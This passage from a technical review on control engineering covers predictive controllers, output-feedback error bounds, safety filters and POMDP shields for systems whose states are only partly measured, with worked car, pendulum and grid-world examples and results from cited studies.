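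One way to handle a nonlinear system is to find coordinates in which it is linear. In a Hammerstein system, for example, the input passes through a fixed nonlinear function before it enters a linear system. If the engineer knows a set of functions whose weighted sum gives this nonlinearity, the Fundamental Lemma holds with those functions of the input in place of the input. The guarantees for linear systems then carry over, but it is hard to verify that a real system belongs to the assumed class.

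The second method relies on a smooth nonlinear system being nearly linear over a small region. The controller keeps replacing its recording with the latest measurements and moves the system slowly enough for them to remain relevant. The system then converges to a neighbourhood of the target from any start close to an equilibrium. A car, for example, can start from any position as long as it does not drive too fast. Researchers have used this method on real water tanks and a soft robot. However, the latest measurements carry little information once the system has settled. The review also calls guaranteeing that outputs stay within limits in this setting "an open challenge".

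Recent work relaxes the need for known functions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven Kernel-based Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees*, forecast each future output with a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each recorded window. They prove recursive feasibility and convergence to a neighbourhood of the target, provided that the horizon is long enough and the forecast error small enough. Their bound on the error for a new window z has the form

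error ≤ √(Γ² − a) · √r(z)

Here r(z) is small near recorded windows and larger far from them, and a is a number computed from the data. The constant Γ limits how complicated the true forecasting function can be. The engineer has to know Γ in advance, along with how many past steps determine the future. The engineer cannot get Γ from the recording, because the function could always vary sharply between the recorded points.

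Strässer, Berberich and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman meets input-output data*, design a feedback controller, though not a predictive one. Koopman methods replace the state with a longer list of functions of the state, and this list evolves almost linearly. Strässer and colleagues build the list from past inputs and outputs and prove that the hidden state converges exponentially to the target. They report that earlier Koopman controllers with such guarantees required measurements of the full state. Lazar's 2025 nonlinear version of the Fundamental Lemma also needs the full state while the data are being recorded.

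The new proof assumes noise-free measurements and uniform observability, which means that the outputs reveal the state under every admissible input sequence. The car with unknown brake strength fails this condition because some input sequences never use the brakes.

*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) criticises existing guarantees for nonlinear systems because they rest on conditions that are often hard to verify in practice. The same criticism applies to Γ and uniform observability. The paper proposes another controller that uses only output measurements to bring the output close to a desired value.

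Some guarantees concern cost instead of limits. *Model Learning Predictive Control in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2021) presents a method that learns a model while controlling a stable, partially observed system, then plans with that model. Over T steps, its total cost exceeds that of the same planner using the true model by an amount that grows roughly as T^(2/3). The average extra cost per step therefore tends to zero, but an individual step could still be dangerous.

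### Identifying a model first

The older approach is to estimate a model from the data, work out how wrong it could be, and design the controller for every model that remains plausible. Balim, Carron and colleagues (2024), in *From Data to Predictive Control*, do this for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Such noise has no upper bound, so no controller can guarantee that a limit on the state will never be broken. They require each limit to hold with a chosen probability at each step:

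P(hᵀ(x(t), u(t)) ≤ 1) ≥ p

where the vector h picks out the limited quantity. As with any guarantee for single steps, violations can still become likely over a long run.

The D2PC method first estimates the unknown parameters by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between reconstructing the hidden states under the current parameters and improving them to fit the reconstruction. It then computes an ellipsoid around the estimate that should contain the true parameters with a chosen probability, and designs a feedback controller that stabilises every system whose parameters lie in it. Finally, a predictive controller adjusts the inputs to respect the limits, with one safety margin for noise and another for uncertain parameters.

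D2PC achieves recursive feasibility by starting each new plan from the state that the previous plan predicted, not from the latest measurement. The feedback controller uses the measurements instead. Noise therefore cannot make the planning problem infeasible, even if an extreme disturbance moves the system far from the plan. If a solution exists at the start and the assumptions hold, every limit holds with its required probability.

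The weak point is the ellipsoid, because its stated probability is correct only in the limit of infinite data. A rigorous version for finite data remains an open problem. Balim and colleagues repeated the estimation on 1,000 simulated recordings of 2,000 steps each, and the 95% ellipsoid contained the true parameters 94.9% of the time.

The test system was a chain of five masses connected by springs and dampers. Sensors measured only the positions, but the controller had to keep each velocity within ±0.3 with at least 95% probability at each step. Over 100,000 simulated runs, the violation rate for the last mass did not exceed 2.2% at any step. It reached 8.9% with a planner that ignored parameter uncertainty.

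### Why the data cannot limit an unnamed quantity

D2PC could limit the velocities because Balim and colleagues supplied the structure of the equations, including how velocity changes position, and left 23 parameters to estimate. The direct data-driven method they used for comparison accepts limits only on measured outputs, so they compared the two methods on position limits alone.

More input-output data would not remove this restriction. Suppose the cart's speed comes from a hidden pressure q, with v = cq for some unknown constant c:

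p(k+1) = p(k) + c q(k)

q(k+1) = q(k) + u(k)/c

Eliminating the pressure q gives the same equation as before, y(k+2) = 2y(k+1) − y(k) + u(k), for every value of c. A controller can therefore forecast the position perfectly and satisfy every condition of the exact-data theorem, but it cannot determine whether q has passed a limit of, say, 1. At a speed of 3, q is 0.3 if c = 10 but 30 if c = 0.1.

Identifying a model from the same data does not help unless the engineer adds knowledge of its structure. A model with arbitrary state variables would reproduce the positions equally well, but none of those variables needs to be the pressure. If the engineer knows that v = cq, a single accurate pressure reading while the cart moves at a known speed determines c. The controller could then turn the limit on q into a limit on the difference between successive positions.

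## How does a controller respect limits on states it cannot measure?

A controller can enforce a limit on a quantity it cannot measure if it has a model that includes the quantity, an estimate of its current value and a bound on the estimate's error. It then plans so that the quantity stays within the limit for every value the error bound allows.

For instance, if the stopping car's estimated speed of 10 m/s may be off by 1 m/s, the car has to reserve 12.1 m for braking instead of 10 m. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines safety as keeping the true state in the safe set for all time, although the controller acts only on the estimate.

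Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer designed such a controller for nonlinear systems in *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds*, whereas most earlier designs covered only linear systems. Their controller needs bounds on the observer's current error, on its future errors, and on how far new measurements can move the estimate away from the model's prediction.

The last requirement is easy to overlook. The plan has to leave room for future corrections to the estimate as well as for the error that remains after them. Suppose the car's estimated speed is 10 m/s, and the bound on its error will shrink from 1 m/s to 0.4 m/s over the next half second. Planning to reserve only 10.4²/10 = 10.8 m by then is not enough, because if the true speed is 11 m/s, the estimate will move towards 11 and the car will still need 12.1 m.

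### When the error bound shrinks

Detectability determines whether an observer can reduce its error. The nonlinear version, incremental input/output-to-state stability, compares two trajectories x and x̃ that receive the same inputs. It requires a function W that is zero when the two states coincide, grows with the distance between them, and satisfies

W(x(k+1), x̃(k+1)) ≤ η W(x(k), x̃(k)) + σ₁(‖w(k) − w̃(k)‖) + σ₂(‖y(k) − ỹ(k)‖)

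with 0 ≤ η < 1. The functions σ₁ and σ₂ increase from zero. If both trajectories have the same disturbances and produce the same observations, the last two terms vanish and W shrinks by at least the factor η at each step. Two states that the sensors cannot tell apart must therefore converge. For the warm brake discs, W can be the difference between two possible temperatures, with η = 0.9. For the faulty battery cell this difference grows, so no such W exists. Other researchers have proved that this property is both necessary and sufficient for a robustly stable observer, which is one whose error stays small when the disturbances and noise are small.

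The error bound of such an observer follows a simple recursion:

e(k+1) = ρ e(k) + σ

Here ρ is the fraction of the error that survives one step, and σ is the most that noise and disturbances can add. After k steps,

e(k) = ρᵏ e(0) + σ (1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, σ = 0.02 and e(0) = 0.5, the bound is about 0.23 after five steps and decreases toward σ/(1 − ρ) = 0.1. With ρ = 1.1 instead, the bound is about 0.93 after five steps and 4.5 after twenty, and it keeps growing.

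The final bound depends strongly on ρ. If σ stays at 0.02, the bound is 0.1 for ρ = 0.8, 0.2 for ρ = 0.9 and 1 for ρ = 0.98. Slightly overestimating how fast the hidden part of the state settles can therefore make the calculated margin far too narrow.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The controller plans a trajectory x̄ with the model, and a feedback law keeps pulling the estimate towards this plan. Let s(k) be a bound on the distance between the two. In a simplified linear form,

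s(k+1) = ρ_c s(k) + γ e(k) + σ_c

The term γe(k) accounts for the observer's corrections. The true state lies within e(k) of the estimate, and the estimate lies within s(k) of the plan, so the tightened constraint is

x̄(k) + d ∈ X for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ e(k) + s(k)

The inputs need a similar margin because the feedback law changes them. Take the first error bound from above, with ρ_c = 0.8, γ = 0.2, σ_c = 0 and a plan that starts at the estimate:

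| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error e | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distance from plan s | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Total margin | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The estimation error has more than halved after five steps, but the total margin has hardly changed.

The main theorem of Köhler and colleagues makes these assumptions:

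- The model is correct apart from disturbances and measurement noise, whose size never exceeds a known number.
- The disturbances add to the state and can push it in any direction.
- The system is detectable, with a known function W.
- The observer's error, measured by the same W, shrinks by a fixed factor at each step apart from the effect of noise and disturbances. These and the error also limit the size of its corrections.
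- A known feedback law can make the system converge to any trajectory the model can produce, again apart from the effect of disturbances.
- There is a terminal set in which a known policy can keep the planned state while respecting the tightened limits.
- The first estimate lies within its stated error bound.
- The first planning problem has a solution.

Then every later planning problem has a solution, and the true state and input stay within their limits at every step. If the limits also bound the state and input, and the cost never falls when the error bounds grow, the long-run average cost is no higher than the worst-case cost at the target.

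The proof again shifts the previous plan by one step. This works because the new error bound never exceeds the one used for that step in the old plan, so the new plan only has to cover states that the old one already covered.

A simpler version starts every plan at the state estimate, as in the table. The controller can then calculate all the margins before it optimises, so planning takes no more computation than in ordinary MPC. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) uses the same kind of observer and margins in a filter around an arbitrary controller.

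### Tighter bounds from past readings

The recursion assumes the worst possible noise at every step. Actual readings can show that the error must be smaller than this assumption implies, and Köhler and colleagues examine several ways to use those readings.

The method that needs the least computation checks how well the observer predicted the latest reading. It uses the prediction error y − ŷ and the size of the observer's correction to calculate a second bound from the detectability inequality, then keeps the smaller of the two bounds.

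Set-membership estimation considers every state that could have produced the recent readings under the assumed noise limits, and takes the distance from the estimate to the farthest such state as the error bound. These bounds are tight, but computing them requires finding the global optimum of a difficult problem. The method can also fail after a single disturbance above the assumed limit, because there may then be no state that fits the data.

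Moving horizon estimation resembles MPC run backwards. It considers the last M steps and chooses a starting state and a sequence of disturbances ŵ that explain the readings best. In this version, it minimises

Σ ηʲ⁻¹ [σ₁(w̄ + ‖ŵ(t−j)‖) + σ₂(‖ŷ(t−j) − y(t−j)‖)] + ηᴹ σ₃(‖x̂(t−M) − x̂_old(t−M)‖), summed over j = 1, …, M

where w̄ is the disturbance limit and x̂_old is the estimate made M steps ago. The last term penalises departures from that older estimate, which summarises the readings before the window. Adding ηᴹe(t−M) to the minimum gives the new error bound, so the method selects the estimate with the smallest bound it can prove. The bound may grow over time if the window is too short, so the researchers keep a simple observer as a backup.

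The methods were compared on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. Sensors measured its position and two tilt angles, but not its velocities or rotation rates. The controller had to fly the quadrotor as far as possible in one direction without crossing a position limit.

All the bounds were larger than the actual errors, typically by a factor of ten or more. The researchers measured errors with a quadratic function, so a factor of ten means a factor of about three in distance. They attributed the gap mainly to worst-case reasoning, since 15 disturbances will rarely all take their worst values at once.

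The check that needed little computation never improved on the precomputed bound. Set-membership estimation reduced the bound by 75% on average but needed a lot of computation. Moving horizon estimation took 5% as much computing time as set-membership estimation. Its bound was 40% lower than the precomputed one, and its actual error was 36% of the simple observer's. Smaller bounds let the quadrotor fly closer to the limit. A controller with fixed worst-case margins did clearly worse.

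### Planning on the best estimate alone

Many controllers, including the fluid-flow controller of Marra and colleagues, treat the estimated state as if it were the true state, an approach called certainty equivalence. This can be enough to bring the system close to its target when the state has no limits. With limits, a robust controller combined with a stable observer still tolerates some estimation error, but Köhler and colleagues describe this result as only qualitative. It does not quantify how much error is acceptable, and it may cover only a small set of starting states.

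The car is 10 m from the wall with an estimated speed of 10 m/s, so it brakes at what appears to be the last safe moment. If its true speed is 11 m/s, it hits the wall at √(121 − 100) ≈ 4.6 m/s. New readings will reveal the error on the way, but the car is already braking as hard as it can.

### Why ordinary MPC does not gather information

Ordinary MPC also doesn't choose actions to improve its own estimate. If the car's brake strength is unknown, a light tap on the brakes early on would reveal it, but a planner that ignores future observations counts only the time lost. An optimal planner would consider every observation it might receive and how it would respond, which usually takes too much computation.

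In *Filter-Aware Model-Predictive Control* (2023), Kayalibay, Mirchev and colleagues compromise by adding a penalty for "trackability", the state estimator's expected error along a planned path. They train a neural network on simulations to predict this error, which keeps planning fast. The method performed much better than regular MPC in visual navigation and on a two-link robot arm. However, a penalty only discourages paths with poor estimates, so it is no substitute for a constraint with an error margin.

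The controller of Köhler and colleagues keeps a margin for estimation error but does not favor paths that would improve its state estimate. Its forecast of future error depends on time and the current error bound, not on the planned path. For the controller to favor more informative paths, the error bound would have to vary with the planned state.

Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, combine both ideas for robots that use cameras. A pretrained vision network and a learned projection compress each image into a few numbers, which should equal a linear function of the state, Cx. The researchers then fit a polynomial b(x) that should exceed the remaining error. For each limit and each future step, the plan has to satisfy

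planned value + worst effect of model errors + worst effect of perception errors ≤ limit

The method optimises the path and the feedback law together, so it can choose a route that keeps b(x) small. In one simulation, a car had to cross a parking lot whose centre was hidden from an overhead camera. The method steered the car around the hidden area, while the certainty-equivalent plan went through it.

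The researchers compared three controllers in four simulations, with 750 runs each. The "light-dark" task is a standard test in which sensors work better in some places than in others. These are the shares of runs that broke a limit:

| Task | Margins and information gathering | Certainty equivalence | Information gathering without margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-dark | 0% | 9.87% | 12.27% |
| Car | 1.6% | 6.53% | 55.87% |
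| Quadrotor | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Seeking information without margins was the worst approach in every task. Certainty equivalence caused no violations in two of the tasks, which shows that a controller can avoid violations without a proof that it will. For the humanoid, the perception error was the same everywhere, so no route could reduce it.

The 1.6% violation rate in the car task matters because the theorem allows no violations. At least one of the theorem's assumptions, or the numerical solution, must have failed in those runs. The perception bound is an obvious candidate because it held at only 99% of the test states, even with 500 or 1,500 calibration points. If failures of the bound were independent, about a quarter of all 30-step runs would have at least one failure, though most would do no harm.

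The guarantee also covers only a single planning horizon. Leeman and colleagues do not prove recursive feasibility, and they caution that b(x) is most reliable near the calibration data. All three runs on a real wheeled robot stayed within the predicted region. The equations of motion were known in every case, and the researchers leave learned dynamics to future work.

### Where the bounds come from when the model is learned

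For a linear system, model error can be treated as an extra disturbance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, writes the system as

x(k+1) = Âx(k) + B̂u(k) + w̃(k), with w̃(k) = Δ_A x(k) + Δ_B u(k) + w(k)

where Δ_A and Δ_B are the errors in the estimated matrices Â and B̂. The extra disturbance depends on what the system is doing. If the car's brakes may be 10% weaker than the model predicts, the error is 0.5 m/s² under full braking and zero while coasting. Combined with a possible speed of 11 m/s, this raises the distance to reserve to 121/9 = 13.4 m.

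Robust MPC can handle w̃ like any other disturbance once it is bounded. If the bound holds only with some probability, so does the guarantee. For linear systems, the amount of data needed for such a bound can sometimes be calculated. *Data-Driven Moving Horizon Estimators for Linear Systems with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2026) derives error bounds that hold with a chosen probability once there are enough recorded trajectories. For a system as small as the cart, with a ten-step window and a 5% chance of error, one condition in its proof requires about 200 recordings.

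Nonlinear systems are harder because the model may be accurate at every recorded state and wrong between or beyond them. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, train a dynamics model, an observer and a certificate together. With exact inputs and measurements, they prove that the estimation error is at most

√(V(0)/ε) · exp(−αt/2) + √(Δ/(αε))

The first term depends on the initial error and decays to zero. The second remains, and Δ includes the largest difference between the learned and true dynamics anywhere in the operating region. The recordings alone cannot determine that maximum, just as they cannot determine the constant Γ in the kernel method of Liu and colleagues. Because the second term scales with the square root of Δ, halving it requires a fourfold reduction in Δ. With the paper's values, α = 1 and ε = 0.2, a Δ of 0.01 gives an error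 bound of 0.22.

In tests, their observer tracked all three variables of the Lorenz equations from measurements of one. After the first second, its root-mean-square error was 0.98, compared with 1.65 for an earlier learned observer. This result is evidence of accuracy on the tested trajectory, but it does not determine Δ. Training also required the full state and its rate of change at 100,000 points, so someone must measure or simulate the hidden variables before the observer can be used.

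One alternative is to accept a small chance that the bound fails. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, learn a dynamics model and use conformal calibration, which sets an error threshold from held-out cases. Their guarantee for a plan of T steps has the form

P(every model error stays within its bound) ≥ 1 − Σ (α_k + g_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

Here α_k is the chosen chance of error at step k. If it is 1% at each of ten steps, the guaranteed probability is at most 90%. The term g_k accounts for differences between the calibration data and the states the robot will visit. It depends on the true dynamics at those states, which the data may not cover. The method gives more weight to nearby calibration points because it assumes that model error changes smoothly. It also requires measurements of the full state.

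*Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) finds all the system matrices consistent with noisy recordings of inputs and states, and plans for the worst of them. The paper proves recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction even when the state measurements are noisy during operation, but the method still needs a reading of every state variable, which gives the controller far more information than readings of only a few.

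Other recent methods work with partial measurements but require more knowledge of the system. *Bounds on Prediction Error When Using an Impulse Response/Equilibrium Model Structure* (2026) bounds future errors, including those of unmeasured outputs, by multiplying the model's misfit to recent measurements by a gain. This needs no probabilistic noise model, but the gain depends on the model's parameters, so errors in those parameters also affect the gain. *Output-feedback model predictive control under dynamic uncertainties using integral quadratic constraints* (2025) allows for uncertain components that have their own dynamics. The engineer must describe these components with inequalities that relate their inputs to their outputs, and supply a bound on the initial estimation error.

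*Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) estimates the state and the model's parameters while the controller is running. Its safety constraints therefore need margins for errors in both estimates from the start, when the controller has learned least.

These methods all rely on assumptions about states that the system has not yet visited. A controller can detect some false assumptions while it runs. If no combination of state and admissible disturbance could have produced the latest readings, the model or one of the bounds must be wrong. But readings that fit the model do not prove that the bounds are right. For example, a car whose brakes are weaker than any in the training data produces normal readings until it brakes.

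## Do the guarantees carry over to a filter around an arbitrary policy?

The safety guarantee of MPC carries over to a filter around any task policy because the proof never uses the cost. Recursive feasibility depends only on the model, the limits and the terminal set. A designer can therefore replace the cost with the distance between the input the policy proposes and the input the system receives, which gives the predictive safety filter. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, did this for policies that learn by trial and error and so have to try actions before anyone knows whether they are safe.

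### Replacing the cost

Let u_p(k) be the input that the task policy proposes at step k. The filter chooses planned inputs û(0), …, û(N−1) that minimise

‖û(0) − u_p(k)‖

subject to the usual MPC constraints: the plan starts at x(k), follows the model, keeps the states in X and the inputs in U, and ends in the terminal set Ω.

The filter then applies û(0). If some admissible plan begins with the proposed input, the smallest distance is zero and the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the nearest input that begins such a plan.

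The car is 11.2 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. The horizon is three seconds, and the terminal set requires the car to be standing still. The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A filter that switches to its fallback would brake fully. The predictive filter instead accelerates at 0.95 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop. If the policy repeats its proposal at the next step, the filter has to brake at 5 m/s², because full braking is then the only admissible plan.

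### Why the system stays safe

Suppose the model is perfect and the planning problem has a solution at step 0. The plan respects all the limits and ends in Ω. Once the filter has applied û(0), the system is exactly at x̂(1), and the remaining N−1 inputs still lead from there to Ω.

The filter now looks for a new plan of N steps that suits the new proposal. If one exists, the argument restarts from that plan. If none exists, the filter solves the same problem with a horizon of N−1 steps. The tail of the old plan solves this shorter problem, so a solution must exist. After j failures in a row, a plan of N−j steps still exists. After N failures in a row, the system has reached Ω, and a known terminal policy takes over.

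The filter therefore always has an input that respects the limits and leads to a state where another such input exists. This holds for any proposal u_p, because u_p appears only in the objective. The policy may act at random, change while it learns, or depend on a memory that the filter has no access to.

In the usual proof, a full-length plan always exists because the old plan can be extended by one input and still end in Ω. Wabersich and Zeilinger need the shorter horizons because they assume less about Ω. The terminal policy must keep the system within its limits forever from any state in Ω, but the system may leave Ω. In their test on a simulated pendulum, Ω contains the states where the pendulum is within 30° of hanging straight down and moving at no more than 30° per second, and the terminal policy applies no torque. A pendulum released at 30° soon exceeds that speed and leaves Ω, but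 it never comes near its limits. An engineer can find a set like this more easily than an invariant one.

The stored plan also helps if the solver runs out of time. With a perfect model, the filter can apply the plan's inputs one after another without solving anything.

### What the filter gives up

Stability does not carry over, because its proof relies on an optimal cost that keeps falling. The filter's objective is zero whenever the proposals are safe, wherever they take the system. If the policy steers a car straight at a target behind an obstacle, the filter can stop the car in front of the obstacle and hold it there forever while satisfying every limit.

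A policy that is stable on its own can lose stability when a filter is added, because some of its inputs no longer have their usual effect on the system. A proof that the policy reaches its target still applies if the filter never intervenes along the way. Otherwise, the engineer needs a new proof.

The filter also doesn't account for the inputs the policy will propose later. In the car example, it allows a little more acceleration and then has to brake fully a tenth of a second later. A controller with a cost on abrupt inputs would have reduced the acceleration immediately. Wabersich and Zeilinger accept that their filter may not control the system "well". They see an advantage in having the filter handle only safety, since it is generally easier to keep a system safe than to find an optimal policy that also respects the limits.

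### With a learned model

Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints to allow for errors in a learned model. Each limit i steps ahead shrinks to a fraction 1 − ε(i) of its real value, where

ε(i) = ε (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

ρ < 1 describes how quickly feedback could bring the system back to its plan, and ε sets the margin. In the pendulum test, ρ was 0.99 and ε was 0.02, so the limits shrink to 98% of their real values after one step, 80% after ten and 62% after twenty, where the plan ends. With the same settings, a plan of 58 steps would have no room left.

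The filter also keeps its plans in regions where the model is accurate enough. The theorem states that for every ε there is some tolerable model error ê > 0. If the error in those regions stays within its estimated bounds for all time with probability at least p, those bounds never exceed ê, and the first planning problem has a solution, then

P(x(k) ∈ X and u(k) ∈ U for all k ≥ 0) ≥ p

The guarantee is probabilistic only because the model's error bounds might not hold. When they do hold, the induction works as before, except that a feedback law has to steer the system back towards the old plan. The proof uses this law only to show that the shorter planning problem has a solution. The filter never runs the law, so the solver still has to find a solution. If the solver fails, replaying the stored inputs is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

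The pendulum had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185° on one side or −60° on the other. Every plan had to bring it back to near the hanging position within one second, even while the policy was learning to swing it up. The policy succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of practice, without breaking a limit. The same kind of policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less as the model improved.

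Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margins by simulation instead of calculating ê, so the test does not confirm that the theorem's conditions held. The filter also received the pendulum's full state, its angle and speed.

### When the filter receives only outputs

Brunke and colleagues extended the filter to hidden states by adding the observer and the error margins of Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer. Each cycle has four steps:

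1. The observer updates its estimate x̂ and the bound on its error. It calculates this bound in up to three ways and keeps the smallest.
2. The task policy proposes an input based on the estimate.
3. The filter looks for a plan whose first input, after a feedback correction, is as close as possible to the proposal. The plan has to respect the tightened limits.
4. If no such plan exists, the filter shortens the horizon as before. After N failures in a row, it follows a known safe policy.

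The plan does not have to start at the estimate, so the old plan can continue from its own next state even after a new reading moves the estimate abruptly.

The theorem guarantees that the true state and the input stay within their limits at every step, whatever the policy proposes. Its assumptions are largely those of Köhler and colleagues' theorem, including a known nominal model and a valid initial error bound. The terminal set can be less restrictive, because the system may leave it as long as a known policy still satisfies the limits for every state within the error bounds. If the set is also invariant, a full-length plan exists at every step.

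Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated mass attached to a nonlinear spring and a damper:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = −0.33 e^(−x₁) x₁ − 1.1 x₂ + u

The sensor measured only the position x₁, which had to stay within ±0.85. The velocity x₂ had to stay within ±2 and the force u within ±6. Each disturbance, including the error in the position reading, could be as large as 0.01. The filter planned 40 steps ahead, with each step lasting 0.25 s, and its estimator used the last 10 steps.

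The mass started at 0.79 with a velocity of 0.7, so it would have crossed the limit in less than a tenth of a second if nothing had slowed it. The task policy applied a sinusoidal force without accounting for the limit, and the mass crossed it immediately when no filter was used. The filter kept the mass within all its limits for the full 60 steps, although the mass came close to the boundary.

An exact first estimate and an initial error bound of zero made this test easier, because the filter never had to handle an unknown starting velocity. Brunke and colleagues' filter handles a hidden state, but it had the correct equations for the spring and damper, and they leave learned models to future work. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle a learned model with a measured state. A filter that handled both a learned model and a hidden state would need a bound on the model's error at unmeasured states.

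### When the noise has no upper limit

Gaussian noise rules out a worst-case guarantee. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (Zhao, Cai and Yin, 2026) instead bounds the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps. It assumes a known linear system and estimates the state with a Kalman filter.

A function h(x) is non-negative where the system is safe. The method first chooses a distance γ that the estimation error will exceed during the whole period with probability at most σ. It then subtracts enough from h to get a stricter function ĥ, so that the true state is safe whenever ĥ(x̂) ≥ 0 and the error is at most γ. At each step, the filter applies the input closest to the proposal that satisfies

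ĥ(Ax̂ + Bu) ≥ α ĥ(x̂) + c

with 0 < α < 1. The safety margin may therefore shrink by only a limited fraction per step, and c adds a reserve against noise. This filter looks one step ahead and has no terminal set.

If the reserve is large enough to offset the noise, the guarantee for T steps is

P(safe for T steps) ≥ (ĥ(x̂(0)) / ĥ_max) · rᵀ − σ

where ĥ_max is an upper bound on ĥ, and r is at most 1 and depends on α, c and the noise. Suppose that the system starts with the greatest possible margin, r = 0.999 and σ = 0.05. The guaranteed probability is about 85% for 100 steps but only 32% for 1,000. If the system starts with half that margin, the formula cannot guarantee more than 50% for any period.

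The theorem also assumes that a suitable input exists at every step. The predictive filters ensure this by storing plans, which this filter does not do.

In one simulation, the sensor measured only velocity, while the safety limit also involved position. Errors in the estimated position then accumulate, and no observer can remove them. A guarantee for a finite period can account for these errors, because their spread after a given number of steps is still finite. Out of 100 runs, none stayed safe without a filter, 5 did with a filter that had no reserve, and 76 did with the reserve. Zhao and colleagues had tuned the reserve to match the success rate of an earlier method, and with a larger reserve 99 runs stayed safe.

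The researchers checked the bound on a linearised inverted pendulum, using only readings of its angle. The share of safe runs was consistently above the bound. However, the proof does not cover this test, because it requires a function h with a maximum and the linear limit has none.

### Shields for systems with finitely many states

Computer scientists have developed a similar filter, called a shield, for systems with a finite number of states. They usually model the system as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which lists the states, the actions, the probability of each transition and the observations each state can produce.

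The shield tracks the belief support, which is the set of all states consistent with the record so far. If this set is B and the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce z}

The shield allows an action only if every set B′ that could result is "winning". A set is winning if a single strategy, using only the observations, reaches the goal with probability one and a failure state with probability zero from every state in the set.

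Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) explain in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that the probabilities themselves do not matter. If any state in the set can lead to failure, the chance of failure is above zero, however unlikely that state is. The designer therefore needs to know only which transitions are possible. If the sole aim is to avoid failure, the model may include transitions that never occur, but it must not omit any that can.

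*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives a simple example. A robot on a grid moves one square with probability 0.8 and slides two squares with probability 0.2. After its first move east, it may be on the second or third square of a row with an obstacle on the fifth. Another move east is harmless from the second square, but from the third the robot could slide into the obstacle, so the shield blocks the move. If the chance of being on the third square is 20%, the chance of a crash is only 4%, but the shield would block the move even if the chance of a crash were one in a million.

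A safe strategy for each possible state is not enough when the controller cannot tell which state it is in. Suppose a robot must reach a charger without ever falling down the stairs, and it is in one of two rooms that look identical. In room A, the left door leads to the charger and the right door to a stairwell. In room B, it is the other way round.

| Action | Result in room A | Result in room B | Allowed if the robot could be in either room? |
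|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | Charger | Stairwell | No |
| Right door | Stairwell | Charger | No |
| Read the room sign | Knows it is in A | Knows it is in B | Yes |
| Wait | Still in A | Still in B | Only if there is a sign to read |

The sets {A} and {B} are both winning, because a robot that knows its room can pick the correct door. The set {A, B} is winning if and only if there is a sign. Without one, either door may lead to the stairs, and waiting never gets the robot to the charger, so the shield has to block any earlier action that could leave the robot unsure which room it is in.

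The shield thus accounts for what the robot could learn later, unlike the output-feedback filter of Brunke and colleagues and the controller that filter builds on. However, the shield does not make the robot read the sign. The proof that the robot reaches its goal assumes that the policy keeps trying every allowed action, and a policy that always waits would never leave the room.

### Shields in training

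Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested shields in six small grid worlds. In one, a rover with noisy sensors has to cross the grid without running out of fuel. In another, a robot has to avoid traps without knowing exactly where it started. The researchers trained policies for 5,000 episodes, each of which could contain at most one violation. In two of the conditions, they removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes. These are the average numbers of violations:

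| Condition | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros were expected, because the shields came from correct models and the theorem rules out violations in that case. The other rows show that a policy trained with a shield is not necessarily safe once the shield is removed. Giving the policy the belief support as extra input, without blocking any actions, did not prevent violations either.

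The shield often sped up learning, because the policy spent less time crashing. In the world with traps, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with a shield it reached the exit after about 47 steps. In a game where the agent had to evade a faster robot, however, a random policy with a shield reached the goal only 8% of the time. In very short episodes of the fuel task, the policy could do better without a shield, because it risked running out of fuel, whereas the shield sent the rover back to recharge.

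Task performance also depends on whether the policy accounts for the shield. Sheng and colleagues tested a planner that simulates many possible futures before each action. In one version, the shield checked only the planner's next action. In the other, it also blocked unsafe actions inside the simulations. On a 9 × 9 fuel task with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal, the planner without a shield scored 742 on average and entered unsafe states 40 times per run. Both shielded versions avoided all unsafe states, but the planner scored −262 when the shield checked only its next action and 905 when the shield also applied inside the simulations. A filter around an unchanged policy can therefore enforce every safety limit and still make the policy much worse at its task.

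### The number of sets

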